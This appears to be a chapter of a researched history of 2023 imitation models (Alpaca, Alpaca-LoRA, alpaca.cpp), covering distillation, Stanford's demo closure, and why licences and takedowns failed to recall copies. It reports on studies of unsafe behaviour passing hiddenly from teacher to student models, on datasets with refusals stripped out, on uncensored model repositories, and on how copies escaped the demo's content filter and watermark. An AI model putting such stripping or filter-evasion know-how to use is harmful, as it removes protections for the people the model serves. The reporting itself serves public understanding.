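It is less clear how well factual knowledge passes on. By the same rough calculation as before, training on R1's text closed about 58% of the gap on GPQA for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen student, compared with 86% on the contest. But GPQA tests reasoning as well as facts, and four of DeepSeek's six students were further behind R1 on the contest than on GPQA. Some knowledge may pass on even through answers to unrelated requests. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues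 (2026) trained a teacher on practice questions for ARC-Challenge, a science exam, then had it answer unrelated general requests. A small Qwen model trained on those answers improved its exam score from 50.0% to 57.3%, while answers from an ordinary teacher brought no gain. Two students from Google's Gemma family hardly improved, so the effect is unreliable.

Gudibande and colleagues also concluded that companies with a large lead in capabilities had only moderate reason to worry about imitation. But they added that if two groups have equally good base models, one can easily copy the other's behaviour without paying people to write examples. Open base models have improved enormously since then, so by their reasoning, companies now have more cause to worry. By 2026, AI companies were accusing competitors of collecting their models' outputs on a large scale. Imitation remains a way of catching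 up, though, and DeepSeek expected that going further would still take stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

### Did refusals carry over?

OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to avoid toxic language and decline some requests. Its conversations on ShareGPT included examples of this behavior, and the imitation models learned it along with ChatGPT's tone and use of lists. Gudibande and colleagues gave their models the openings of texts that tend to draw toxic continuations from language models, then scored the results with an automatic toxicity detector. Models trained on more ChatGPT text produced less toxic output because they had learned to decline as ChatGPT did. The researchers considered this a real benefit of imitation, since it saves developers from paying for examples of this behavior.

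A student model can learn refusals this way only if the training text contains them. DeepSeek gave R1 safety training using 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe, but according to *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025), there is no record of similar training for R1's distilled students. Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, found that these students were consistently less safe than the models DeepSeek had built them on. In *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025), six distilled models scored 74.0% on a test of recognising risky content in Chinese, slightly below the originals' 76.2%. Additional safety training more than reversed the loss, raising the distilled models to 83.1%.

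In an experiment by Mansurov and colleagues, student models almost never learned a teacher model's refusals when the training text didn't show them. The researchers trained teachers to refuse only under a particular condition, and the teachers refused at least 99% of the time when it was met. Students trained on the teachers' ordinary answers refused in about 1% of such cases. When students instead learned to match the teacher's probabilities for every token, as in Hinton's original method, they refused 57.5% of the time on average. Someone copying a model through a commercial API usually gets only the text, not the probabilities.

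Attitudes less tied to a specific condition can pass through ordinary text, even when nobody can see them there. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) trained two versions of one teacher model to make opposite choices when a task conflicted with human safety. Both versions then answered the same science and mathematics questions, and the researchers trained student models on only the correct answers. In scenarios where reaching a business goal risked hurting someone, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen student avoided the harm 58.7% of the time if it had learned from the cautious teacher and 31.0% if it had learned from the other.

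Tang and Yen found much weaker effects with a second teacher family, and the students' scores on standard tests of refusing harmful requests showed no consistent pattern. A model's willingness to refuse and its judgement about harm are apparently separate, and distillation can change one without the other. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) likewise reports unsafe behaviour passing from teacher to student through filtered data, although the effect varied a lot between training runs.

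In 2023 the more immediate problem was that some people did not want the refusals. Anyone with a dataset could edit it, and versions without refusals soon circulated. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) examines 500 responses from each of ten public datasets. The only dataset labelled "de-aligned", meaning that its refusals should have been removed, had no refusals in its sample, while the samples from seven ordinary datasets averaged 58 each. By July 2023 the *New York Times* was reporting on chatbots without guardrails from independent programmers and volunteers, according to a First Amendment Coalition summary.

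*Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) found 12,360 repositories on Hugging Face connected with removing safety guardrails. Of these, 3,471 held original models and another 8,164 held compressed copies, which other users could download and run.

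## Why did Stanford close the demo, and what had already been copied?

In March 2023, Stanford offered the Alpaca model to the public only through a web demo. Stanford could change the demo's rules or turn it off, but it had no such control over the training data, which anyone could download from the day of the announcement. By the time Stanford closed the demo, other people had been running their own versions of the model for about a week.

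### The demo's safeguards

Taori and colleagues opened the demo partly to find problems that their own tests had missed, and they asked visitors to flag worrying answers. They also thought a public chatbot could spread harmful content and make spam, fraud and disinformation easier, so they took some precautions.

The Stanford team added a content filter that used OpenAI's moderation API, a service that checks text for content such as hate, sexual material, self-harm and violence. This was sensible, but it did not cover all the risks they had named, because disinformation can be polite and fluent and contain none of the material the filter checks for.

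The demo also watermarked its answers, using a method that Kirchenbauer and colleagues had published earlier that year. Before the model writes each token, the software uses the previous one to split the vocabulary at random into a green list and a red list, then makes the green tokens more likely. Readers are unlikely to notice. Somebody who knows the rule can reconstruct the lists and count the green tokens, $G$, in a text of $T$ tokens. If a fraction $\gamma$ of the vocabulary is green, ordinary text should contain about $\gamma T$ green tokens, and the score

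$$z = \frac{G - \gamma T}{\sqrt{T\gamma(1-\gamma)}}$$

measures how far a text exceeds that.

Suppose half the vocabulary is green. A 200-token text with 135 green tokens scores 4.9, which would happen by chance in fewer than one in a million texts. A 65-token text with 44 green tokens has almost the same share but scores only 2.9, and a few ordinary texts in every thousand would score as high. Alpaca's training answers averaged 65 tokens, so many of the demo's answers were probably too short to identify with confidence. Taori and colleagues promised only that others could detect Alpaca's text "with some probability".

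Finally, the terms of use limited visitors to non-commercial purposes and to whatever LLaMA's licence allowed.

Taori and colleagues acknowledged that people could get around the demo's safeguards once the weights were released, or by training a model themselves, but they still hoped to set an example for other developers. The filter and the watermark were separate software running alongside the model, so a person who trained LLaMA on Stanford's data got neither. The data didn't carry Stanford's watermark because text-davinci-003 had written it, and Stanford watermarked only the demo's output.

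### Why the demo closed

Stanford took the demo down on 21 March, eight days after the announcement, according to The Stanford Daily. The newspaper also says this was less than a week after the release, which doesn't match the date it gives. In a note on the announcement page, the group wrote that it had mostly achieved its aim of presenting the research in an accessible way. It said it was closing the demo because of hosting costs and "the inadequacies of our content filters".

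The costs are plausible, because a demo keeps costing money for as long as people use it, even after training is paid for. One A100 rented around the clock at $4 an hour costs $768 over eight days, more than Stanford had spent on Alpaca's data and training together. The group may have had cheaper machines, but a popular demo may have needed several.

The group gave no details about the filters, such as what kinds of answers had got through. Two news sites gave hallucination as a reason for the closure in their headlines. AI Business' *That Was Fast* reported that Stanford had pulled the demo "for Hallucinating", and Gizmodo's headline reads *Stanford Researchers Take Down Alpaca AI Due to ‘Hallucinations’ and Rising Costs*. Both articles quote Stanford's statement, which doesn't mention hallucination, and Gizmodo says further down that there was "no word about exactly what went wrong".

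Hallucination is an unlikely reason for the closure. Stanford knew about the problem before it opened the demo, and its announcement included Alpaca's wrong answer about the capital of Tanzania as an example. There was also no reason to expect a filter for hate and violence to stop a model from getting a capital city wrong. The group may have become more worried about false answers once the public was using the demo, but neither article offers evidence of that.

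Gizmodo also told its readers that they could no longer get a working copy of Alpaca, but this was true only of Stanford's version. On 2 April the Daily reported that a live demo of an independent copy, Alpaca-LoRA, was running on Hugging Face.

### What Stanford left online

Stanford closed the demo but did not withdraw any of the files, and AI Business reported that the dataset and fine-tuning code were still on GitHub. The group had released the data, the program that generated it, and the training settings on 13 March. In an early version of the announcement, Taori and colleagues said they were holding back the training code because Hugging Face's software did not yet officially support LLaMA. The code was available by 16 March, when outsiders used it to train their own Alpaca.

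Stanford had intended from the start to release Alpaca's weights and had asked Meta for guidance. Hashimoto's research group, Tatsu Lab, uploaded a weight diff on 13 April, 23 days after the demo closed, according to the upload log for its *alpaca-7b-wdiff* (2023). As with Vicuna's diff, users had to combine it with LLaMA's weights to recover the full model. The project's GitHub page then had instructions for doing this, while a notice from the lab near the top still described the demo as "suspended until further notice".

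Closing the demo was therefore not a failed attempt to recall Alpaca. Stanford had argued that publishing the data and weights added little risk once people knew the recipe, and it evidently still thought so in April. Still, it was a little odd that the group closed a filtered version of the model partly because the filter wasn't good enough, then three weeks later gave people the means to run the model without a filter.

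### The first copies

Eric Wang, a Stanford graduate who was not one of Alpaca's authors, made the earliest independent copy whose history is easy to trace. The commit log for this project, Alpaca-LoRA, records each saved change and starts on 13 March, the day of Stanford's announcement. Stanford saved the files for its announcement page at 08:15 Pacific time that morning. According to the file list for *Alpaca-LoRA* (2023), Wang saved the project's first files, including Stanford's complete dataset, at 14:34 that afternoon. The project was therefore almost three weeks old on 2 April, when the Daily dated it to the previous week.

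Before Hugging Face supported LLaMA, Eric Wang told users to install Jason Phang's unofficial version of Hugging Face's software. Wang's program then downloaded LLaMA from an unofficial copy on Hugging Face. The last item on the project's to-do list was "Better disclaimers about why using LLaMA without permission is very bad!"

At 15:10 on 14 March, the project page still promised an adapter once training finished. By 20:47 the adapter was available, with a link to try it on Colab, Google's service for running code on its own machines. *Alpaca-LoRA* describes training within five hours on a single RTX 4090, a graphics card made for gaming computers. The upload log for *alpaca-lora-7b* (2023), which Eric Wang posted on Hugging Face under the username tloen, also gives 14 March. So anyone could download a working imitation of Alpaca less than 37 hours after Stanford saved its announcement page.

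It wasn't an exact copy. Eric Wang published its answers to eight requests next to Stanford's and judged the two comparable, "though possibly with more minor mistakes". Both models said the king of France in 2019 was Emmanuel Macron, and both listed territories among Canada's provinces. The copy failed a standard programming exercise called FizzBuzz, in which a program prints one word for multiples of three, another for multiples of five and both words for multiples of both. Stanford's model got this right. But the copy wrote a correct program to print the first ten Fibonacci numbers, while Stanford's model wrote one that prints eleven.

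Eight requests are far too few to show which model was better, but the copy was plainly usable. Stanford had not released Alpaca's weights, so Eric Wang presumably got Alpaca's answers from the public demo. While the demo was open, anyone building a copy could compare its answers with Alpaca's.

On 16 March a programmer with the username antimatter15 created alpaca.cpp, a program for chatting with the model on an ordinary computer. Ecosyste.ms' *antimatter15/alpaca.cpp* lists the creation time as 10:58 UTC, or 03:58 in California. According to antimatter15's *alpaca.cpp*, the model was Eric Wang's adapter combined with LLaMA and compressed to about four gigabytes. This took no new training. People could download the file by torrent or through IPFS, another peer-to-peer network. Links in both systems identify a file by a fingerprint computed from its contents, so they can keep working as long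 as somebody keeps a copy online.

The file was almost certainly in circulation before Stanford closed its demo. The torrent link is undated, but the program was useless without the file, and the program was already popular. By 18 March it had 3,457 stars (bookmarks from GitHub users), according to Changelog Nightly's *semantic-kernel, KoAlpaca, tarsila, alpaca.cpp, chains and more!* (2023). Changelog Nightly had counted 981 two days earlier.

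Also on 16 March, Replicate, a company that runs models in the cloud, published *Train and run Stanford Alpaca on your own machine* (2023), which explains how to repeat Stanford's full training. The reader downloads a slightly modified version of Stanford's code, puts LLaMA's weights in a folder, converts them to Hugging Face's format and starts the training with one command. Replicate's run took about an hour and a half on four A100s, or six processor-hours, compared with 24 for Stanford's first run. At the rate Stanford paid, Replicate's run would cost about $24.

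Replicate was stricter about permission than Eric Wang. It told readers to apply to Meta for the weights and to keep their model private if they uploaded it to Replicate's service. Its method was also closer to Stanford's. Both projects used Stanford's data, but Replicate also used Stanford's training script and changed all the model's weights, while Wang's Alpaca-LoRA trained only a small add-on.

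Others soon extended these copies. Eric Wang set up a demo page on Hugging Face on 16 March, according to the log for tloen's *alpaca-lora* (2023). On 18 March, another user uploaded an adapter for the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model, according to the log for baruga's *alpaca-lora-13b* (2023). A Korean version of Alpaca appeared on GitHub the same day. RepositoryStats' *serge-chat / serge* dates Serge, a web page for chatting with Alpaca on one's own computer, to 19 March.

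| Date in March 2023 (Pacific time) | What appeared | Time before the demo closed |
|---|---|---|
| 13th, 14:34 | First files of Alpaca-LoRA, with Stanford's full dataset | 7.4 to 8.4 days |
| 14th, between 15:10 and 20:47 | Alpaca-LoRA's adapter | 6.1 to 7.4 days |
| 16th, 03:58 | alpaca.cpp | 4.8 to 5.8 days |
| 16th | Replicate's instructions and Alpaca-LoRA's demo page | 4 to 6 days |
| 18th | 13-billion-parameter adapter and Korean version | 2 to 4 days |
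| 19th | Serge | 1 to 3 days |

The last column gives ranges because the Daily reported only the day of the closure. The first row is less certain because the time of a commit comes from the programmer's own computer, and a programmer can save a file some time before making it public. Hugging Face recorded the upload of the adapter itself, so the second row is more reliable. By that measure, Stanford's demo ran for at least six days after the first independent copy was available.

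The closure did not slow the copying much, if at all. Between 22 and 24 March, volunteers updated Alpaca-LoRA's page with links to French, German, Thai and Italian versions. Eric Wang removed some code for downloading LLaMA on 23 March as a precaution, but left the project online.

### How the copies became so cheap

LoRA, the method that Nomic and the Baize group also used, made it possible to train Alpaca-LoRA on a gaming card. As in the Baize example, a rank-8 correction to a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has only 65,536 numbers to train, in two thin tables, $A$ and $B$. Rank 8 means that $A$ reduces the layer's 4,096 input numbers to eight, which $B$ expands back to 4,096, so the correction can respond to only eight features of the input. That would severely limit a model learning English from scratch, but it matters much less for one that can already write and only has to learn to answer requests.

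The smallest LLaMA model has 32 layers. An adapter that corrects two such matrices in each layer has

$$2 \times 32 \times 65{,}536 \approx 4.2 \text{ million}$$

numbers, which take up about 17 megabytes at four bytes each. This is slightly less than Stanford's 21.7-megabyte data file. The complete model, which Willison put at 13.48 gigabytes, is about 800 times as large.

LoRA also saves memory during training, because the fixed weights don't need the extra numbers that bring ordinary fine-tuning to 112 gigabytes. Tatsu Lab estimated that the total falls to about 28 gigabytes, which is still more than the 24 on an RTX 4090. So Eric Wang also used bitsandbytes, a program by Tim Dettmers that can store the fixed weights in eight bits each instead of 32.

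| Task | Bytes for each original weight | Memory for 7 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 16 | 112 GB |
| LoRA with 32-bit weights | 4 | 28 GB |
| LoRA with 8-bit weights | 1 | 7 GB |
| Running the model with 4-bit weights | 0.5 | 3.5 GB |

These figures exclude the tiny adapter and the larger intermediate results of the calculations. With the 8-bit version, a 24-gigabyte card has plenty of room for both.

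Somebody who wanted to use Eric Wang's adapter still needed LLaMA and the right software to combine the two. antimatter15 did this for them. Since

$$W_0x + BAx = (W_0 + BA)\,x$$

one can add the correction to the original weights $W_0$ once and for all, and get an ordinary model of the ordinary size. Eric Wang's to-do list of 14 March had included this step. The merged model then worked with llama.cpp, Georgi Gerganov's program for running LLaMA without a powerful graphics card, on which antimatter15 had based alpaca.cpp.

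The remaining step was quantization. At the time, llama.cpp took the weights in groups of 32 and stored one scale, $s$, for each group and a small whole number, $q$, for each weight, so that

$$w \approx s\,q$$

Four bits can represent 16 different values of $q$. If the largest weight in a group is 0.14 and the scale is 0.02, a weight of 0.053 becomes 3 × 0.02, or 0.06. The model contains billions of these small errors, but many of them cancel out.

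Each weight took four bits, and every 32 weights shared a 32-bit scale, which made five bits per weight in all. LLaMA's smallest model has about 6.7 billion weights, so the file came to roughly 4.2 gigabytes. It was less than a third of the size of the original and fitted in the memory of an ordinary laptop.

alpaca.cpp's model was a compressed version of an approximate copy of Stanford's, and nobody had measured how far it fell short of the original. On the day of the announcement, Willison noted that Stanford had probably tested the full-sized model, and that he had not seen a robust comparison with the 4-bit version.

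Speed had been a problem only days before. Willison reported that on 11 March Artem Andreenko ran the 4-bit LLaMA on a Raspberry Pi, a computer the size of a credit card, at ten seconds per token, or almost 11 minutes for a 65-token answer. On 13 March Anish Thite got it running on a Pixel 6 phone at 26 seconds per token, and a day later an older Pixel 5 produced about one token per second. antimatter15 demonstrated alpaca.cpp on a MacBook Air in a real-time recording.

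Each person in this chain could use what others had already made or paid for. Meta had pretrained LLaMA, Stanford had bought the data, and Eric Wang had provided the adapter. By the time alpaca.cpp appeared, copying the model only required downloading a file about the size of a film.

### What is still online in 2026

Eric Wang's demo page on Hugging Face now shows a runtime error. Stanford's code and data were still public in late May 2026, according to Ecosyste.ms' *awesome-llama*, more than three years after Stanford closed its demo. The European Open Source AI Index still links to the data and the weight diff.

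Stanford's GitHub project gained 17,500 stars and 2,400 forks (users' own copies of the code) in its first three weeks, by 2 April 2023. That was about 60% of the 30,252 stars and 3,991 forks it had in May 2026. Making a fork takes a single click and doesn't require training anything, so The Daily exaggerated when it described each one as a new version of the model.

Volunteers have kept working on the data. Gene Ruebsamen started the AlpacaDataCleaned project on 21 March 2023, the day Stanford closed the demo, and its most recent change was in March 2026, according to Ecosyste.ms.

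The dataset is easy to use because torchtune, a library for fine-tuning language models, has a built-in loader for it. The loader, PyTorch's *torchtune.datasets.alpaca dataset*, downloads the file from Stanford's Hugging Face page by default. It uses Stanford's three columns, "instruction", "input" and "output", and can exclude the prompt from the loss, as Stanford did. People can also load their own data this way if they convert it to the same columns.

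Some people still train on those answers. In *Qwen Alpaca GGUF*, ciphermosaic describes fine-tuning a small version of Qwen2.5, a family of models from 2024, on Stanford's dataset as a learning exercise. ciphermosaic trained a LoRA adapter, merged it into the model, compressed the result and put it on Hugging Face for others to run. Eric Wang and antimatter15 had done the same with LLaMA within a few days in 2023. The exercise probably didn't improve the model much, since Alibaba had already trained it to follow instructions, but the dataset suits a beginner because it is small, free and well documented.

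The ShareGPT conversations have also been used to test how fast a server can run a language model. Real conversations vary a lot in length, so they make a more realistic test than artificial requests of a fixed size. The instructions for vLLM, a widely used program for running models on servers, include a command for downloading the ShareGPT file from an anonymous account on Hugging Face. AWS Labs' *real dataset testing*, a guide from Amazon's cloud business, uses "sharegpt" as the name of a file format in which users can supply their own conversations.

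NVIDIA's testing tool, AIPerf, downloads the file automatically. In the example run in NVIDIA's *profile with share gpt dataset*, the program finds no local copy, so it downloads one from the same anonymous account and saves 73,499 conversations, although the test sends only 20 requests. An engineer timing a server therefore ends up with tens of thousands of strangers' ChatGPT conversations on disk, including some in which people disclosed personal details.

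## Could licences, terms of use or takedown notices recall the models?

Almost every part of Alpaca came with legal restrictions. Meta licensed LLaMA for non-commercial research only, OpenAI barred its customers from using its models' answers to build competing models, and Stanford put a non-commercial licence on its dataset. Taori and colleagues gave Meta's and OpenAI's conditions as reasons for limiting Alpaca to academic research. The restrictions probably discouraged some companies from building products on these models, but did very little to recover files from people who already had them.

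### Three sets of restrictions

Meta's *LLaMA License Agreement* allowed a licensee to copy, modify and distribute the model, but only for the licensee's own non-commercial research. A licensee who tried to transfer the licence without Meta's written consent lost it. The ban on commercial use also covered anything built from LLaMA and any text LLaMA produced. A breach ended the licence automatically, and Meta could end it at any time by giving notice. The agreement did not require former licensees to delete the files, but anyone who kept using them risked a lawsuit.

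The 14 March version of OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2023) was a contract with the people who used its services. It barred them from using "output from the Services to develop models that compete with OpenAI". The terms did not define "compete", so Stanford could have argued that a free research model was not a competitor. Customers who complied with the terms received whatever rights OpenAI had in the answers, for any purpose including sale. If a customer broke the ban, OpenAI could suspend or close the account and seek a court order.

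Stanford released its data under CC BY-NC 4.0, a standard Creative Commons licence that lets anyone copy, share and adapt the material for non-commercial purposes if they give credit. The licence is irrevocable, so Stanford could stop hosting the file but could not withdraw permission from people who kept to the terms. This made recall harder, because those people could keep the data and continue to share it.

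| Restriction | Whom it binds | Main prohibition | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA licence | People who accepted it, and everyone else if Meta owns copyright in the weights | Commercial use, and passing the licence on | The licence ends, and Meta can sue or send takedown notices |
| OpenAI's terms | OpenAI's users | Using answers to develop competing models | OpenAI can close the account, seek a court order or claim damages |
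| CC BY-NC 4.0 | Anyone who copies the dataset, as far as Stanford owns copyright in it | Commercial use, and use without credit | Permission ends, and Stanford can sue |

Stanford added a notice that models trained on the data should not be used outside research, but it is doubtful that the data licence could enforce this. Legal scholars Henderson and Lemley (2024) point out in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* that a model counts as a derivative of its training data only if it is substantially similar to a particular work in it. Because a model is a file of numbers, it will rarely meet that test.

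### Why OpenAI's terms did not follow the data

Stanford had to accept OpenAI's terms to use text-davinci-003, but a hobbyist could download the finished dataset from GitHub without making any agreement with OpenAI. American law treats these two situations very differently.

The best-known explanation comes from *ProCD, Inc. v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a case about telephone directories. ProCD spent more than $10 million combining directories into a database, which it sold to the public on discs for non-commercial use only. Matthew Zeidenberg bought a copy and resold the listings online. The court assumed that nobody owned copyright in the listings, but still held him to the licence because he had accepted it by using the software. Judge Easterbrook contrasted the licence with copyright, which applies to everyone. Contracts generally affect only the people who make them, and "strangers may do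 as they please". The licence would not bind someone who found one of ProCD's discs on the street, although copyright would still protect the program on it.

By the same reasoning, Stanford was in Zeidenberg's position, and people who downloaded its data were in the finder's position. OpenAI might have had a claim against Stanford for breach of contract, but winning would not have given it any right to the copies on other people's computers. ShareGPT was similar, because users had sent their conversations to a website that OpenAI did not run, and a program could collect them without logging in to ChatGPT.

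Andrew Ng (2023), in *When One Machine Learning Model Learns From Another*, asked whether a company that had never agreed to OpenAI's terms was bound by them when it scraped ShareGPT. Henderson and Lemley answer that it probably isn't, as long as it does not get the data from OpenAI itself. *Demystifying OpenAI's Terms of Use with Regards to Dataset Licenses*, a blog post, goes further and argues that customers own their outputs and can publish them under any licence they like. But it leaves out the condition that OpenAI gave its rights only to customers who complied with the terms.

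The position is less clear for downloaders who had their own OpenAI accounts, as many must have. They had accepted the terms, and the ban covers output from OpenAI's services without limiting this to answers the customer requested. OpenAI could have argued that the ban applied to them too, but it would have had to identify them and pursue them separately.

Even Stanford might have had a defence. Federal copyright law overrides state-law claims, including contract claims, that amount to copyright claims under another name. Easterbrook held that an ordinary contract between two parties survives this test, and many courts have followed that decision, but others have not. In 2022, a federal appeals court in New York rejected a claim by Genius, a website where fans write out song lyrics, that Google had broken the site's terms by copying the lyrics. Genius did not own the lyrics, and the court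 held that its contract claim was really about copying. Henderson and Lemley consider training on a chatbot's answers to be almost the same situation.

Henderson and Lemley also cite a 2024 ruling by a federal court in California, the state where OpenAI's terms require disputes to be heard if they do not go to arbitration. The social network X had sued a company for collecting public posts, and Judge Alsup found that X was using its terms to set up a "private copyright system". Henderson and Lemley expect courts to be less likely to enforce bans on competing models than bans on harmful uses. Lemley has criticised such contracts since the 1990s and took part in the ProCD case as a lawyer for an outside group, so he is not a neutral observer. A court that followed Easterbrook could well have enforced OpenAI's ban against Stanford, but that would not have recalled the data.

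### Meta's takedown notices

Meta was in a stronger position than OpenAI, at least in theory, because it claimed copyright in LLaMA and could therefore make demands of people who had never signed anything. It approached Hugging Face within days of the leak. In one case, osanseviero told the owner of a LLaMA demo page, in *Legal issue(s)*, that Meta had asked for its removal. Hugging Face was investigating, and osanseviero asked both sides to explain their positions publicly. In the only visible reply, a user points out that a link in the post is dead.

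On 20 March 2023, OpSec Online asked GitHub on Meta's behalf to remove a project called llama-dl (Meta, *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email*, 2023). OpSec had looked at some of the project's forks and believed that most or all of them also infringed Meta's rights. Because the project and its forks made up more than 100 repositories, GitHub applied the notice to all 403 of them.

GitHub disabled 403 copies of llama-dl, a short program that fetched LLaMA's weights from somewhere else. This did not remove the weights, which remained available through torrents. By the time GitHub published its record of the notice on 21 March, alpaca.cpp's model was almost certainly in circulation too.

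Sending a takedown notice is also easier than defending it in court. Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, an American law, websites can avoid liability for what their users upload if they remove material when a copyright owner complains. The complainant doesn't have to prove ownership first, and OpSec swore only that it was authorised to act for the owner of the right. According to GitHub's *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Counter Notice*, a user who objects gets the material back after 10 to 14 days unless the owner has started legal action. If users had objected, Meta would have had to sue individual programmers to keep the material offline, and persuade a court that it owned copyright in the weights.

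It apparently never did. Henderson and Lemley report that Meta gave up on the notices as LLaMA spread and people began to contest them.

Copies of LLaMA stayed on Hugging Face too. A takedown notice can still work against a group that would rather not contest it. AI-Radar's *Meta's Legal Notice and Heretic's Response* describes how the Heretic project removed Llama-derived models after receiving a notice from Meta, but only from the repositories it controlled.

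### Are weights and outputs protected by copyright?

Meta assumed in its takedown notices that it owned copyright in LLaMA, but Henderson and Lemley doubt it. American copyright requires a human author. Meta's researchers selected the training data and the method, but an automatic process set the model's billions of numerical weights. Copyright also excludes anything purely functional, such as a procedure or a method of operation, and weights are essentially instructions for turning an input into an output.

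Courts protect the machine code of ordinary software, the ones and zeros that a computer runs, even though another program generates it. Henderson and Lemley distinguish machine code from model weights because machine code is a translation of something a programmer wrote. Weights are not a translation of human-written text in the same sense.

Meta would have had difficulty claiming instead that LLaMA was a protected compilation of its training data. It had not written most of that data, and gathering whatever is available online takes too little creativity to qualify. The argument would also have been awkward to make in public, because it would have helped authors who were suing AI companies on the ground that models contain copies of their books.

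The official position on outputs is clearer. The US Copyright Office published guidance on 16 March 2023, three days after Stanford announced Alpaca. In its example, a user asks for a poem about copyright law in the style of Shakespeare. The user chooses the subject and style, but the machine determines the rhymes and words, so no human is the author. In a January 2025 report, the Office again concluded that prompts alone generally give a user too little control over the result to be its author. Two months later, a federal appeals court in Washington agreed that a work needs a human author in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, a case about an image whose supposed author was a machine.

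Neither the 2025 report nor the *Thaler* ruling settles who owns weights, although their emphasis on human authorship supports Henderson and Lemley's view. That emphasis applies more directly to Alpaca's data, because text-davinci-003 wrote nearly all of it, so probably nobody owns the individual answers. Stanford may have some claim to the selection and arrangement, but a program did most of the selecting. People don't need permission to copy what nobody owns, so Stanford's non-commercial licence on the data may have restricted very little.

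The start-up Ross trained a legal research tool on editorial text from Westlaw, a legal database. In autumn 2026, according to TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026), a court held that this was not fair use, the copyright exception that allows some copying without permission. Henderson and Lemley had argued that training a new model on an older one's outputs looked like the sort of transformative use that the exception protects. The Ross decision weakens that argument, and so might help a model's owner, where the training text is protected and the new product competes with the copyright owner's. It matters much less for a chatbot's answers, which probably aren't protected. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* also notes that the court took care to say this was not a generative AI case.

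### Weight diffs and merged models

LMSYS, the Koala group and Stanford all acted as though Meta's licence was binding. Each wanted to publish a model that contained LLaMA, but the licence did not let them pass on permission to use LLaMA, so anyone who received the complete model would have held a modified LLaMA without a licence from Meta.

Weight diffs got round this because they were useless without LLaMA. Suppose one of LLaMA's weights is 0.412 and fine-tuning lowers it to 0.409. The diff contains only −0.003, which does not reveal either number. A user needs the 0.412 to recover the 0.409, and the researchers could assume the user had got it from Meta after filling in the application form.

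Releasing Alpaca as a diff, the difference between its weights and LLaMA's, relied entirely on the assumption that users had obtained LLaMA officially. To recover Alpaca, a user converted LLaMA's weights to Hugging Face's format, downloaded the diff and ran one command, which gave the same result with a leaked copy of LLaMA as with an official one. The diff could itself arguably be a derivative work, which LLaMA's licence also covers, because it was calculated from every one of LLaMA's weights. Meta does not seem to have objected.

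A diff also had to be added to LLaMA only once, because one person could share the result with everyone else. The volunteer who did this for Geng and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter Koala model published the commands, which download a copy of LLaMA from the Hugging Face account of a user called nyanko7, download the diff, add the two together and convert the result. The volunteer then offered seven versions of Koala in two sizes. In one month, people downloaded the complete 7-billion-parameter version 3,261 times.

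The page for the merged model still had a notice limiting the model to academic research, subject to LLaMA's licence, OpenAI's terms and ShareGPT's privacy practices. But users no longer had to apply to Meta or prove that they were researchers.

### Did the terms matter more to large companies?

A business has more reason than a hobbyist to take such a notice seriously, because it has money to lose in a lawsuit and lawyers who read licences. In July 2023 the law firm Ballard Spahr (2023) told readers that LLaMA and Vicuna were available for non-commercial purposes such as research. Nomic had already rebuilt GPT4All on another base model because users wanted to sell things they made with it.

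The accusation against Google suggests that OpenAI's terms worried people at large companies too. In late March 2023, The Information reported that Jacob Devlin, an AI researcher, had resigned from Google over the training of its chatbot, Bard. According to Android Authority's summary, Devlin had told chief executive Sundar Pichai and other senior managers that the Bard team was using ChatGPT data from ShareGPT. TechRadar's *Google denies that Bard AI copied ChatGPT’s homework* adds that Devlin thought this would clearly break OpenAI's terms and might make Bard's answers sound like ChatGPT's. The Information also reported that Google stopped using the data after his warning. Devlin joined OpenAI and later returned to Google.

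Google spokesperson Chris Pappas said, "Bard is not trained on any data from ShareGPT or ChatGPT." That contradicts the main accusation, although the present tense does not rule out an earlier experiment that was abandoned. The public evidence does not show which account is right.

On 30 March, while the press was reporting Google's denial, LMSYS announced Vicuna and presented its ShareGPT training data as a selling point. For Google, a direct competitor of OpenAI, the same practice was embarrassing enough that it felt it had to deny it, even though it was far from clear that OpenAI's terms applied to conversations scraped from another website. Google may have worried as much about looking like an imitator as about the law.

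The pattern has exceptions. The newsletter article *AI's Copyright Boomerang* reports that Elon Musk testified in April 2026 that xAI had "partly" used OpenAI's outputs to train its chatbot, Grok. Musk said AI companies generally do this. So OpenAI's terms may have made large companies more discreet about using its outputs, but have not always stopped them.

There is no sign that OpenAI took legal action against Alpaca, Vicuna, Koala or GPT4All, or asked anyone to remove their data. Henderson and Lemley, writing at the end of 2024, knew of no model developer that had sought damages or a court order under terms like these. They found only account suspensions and threats of suspension, such as OpenAI's ban on the developer of a chatbot that imitated an American presidential candidate. Under its terms, OpenAI did not give up its rights by delaying action, so its silence in 2023 was not permission.

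OpenAI had good reasons not to sue. Damages would have been hard to prove against universities giving away small models. Henderson and Lemley also point out that AI companies train on text scraped from other people's websites, sometimes against those websites' terms. A company that asked a court to enforce its own terms strictly would help website owners enforce theirs against it, and if it lost, the ruling would show that its terms were weak. By 2026 the complaints had moved to larger targets, and Semafor's *US firms accused Chinese rivals of training their AIs using American models* (2026) describes OpenAI complaining to Congress about DeepSeek.

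### Models built to avoid the restrictions

The most reliable way to avoid OpenAI's terms was to have people write the answers. Databricks, an American data company, had first copied Alpaca's approach by training a model called Dolly on Stanford's data in March 2023, which left customers unsure whether they could use Dolly commercially. For Dolly 2.0, released on 12 April, more than 5,000 Databricks employees wrote about 15,000 requests and answers. The company used these to fine-tune Pythia, an open base model without Meta's restrictions, and allowed commercial use of the data and the model. It acknowledged that Dolly 2.0 was not state of the art.

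OpenAssistant relied on volunteers instead. The project, organised by the German non-profit LAION, released its dataset a few days after Dolly 2.0. More than 13,500 people contributed to its 161,443 messages in 35 languages and rated their quality. Using volunteers avoided the problem of OpenAI's terms, but Meta's terms still applied to the models that OpenAssistant trained on LLaMA rather than Pythia. It had to publish the LLaMA versions in a form that users could decode only with the original weights, much like a diff.

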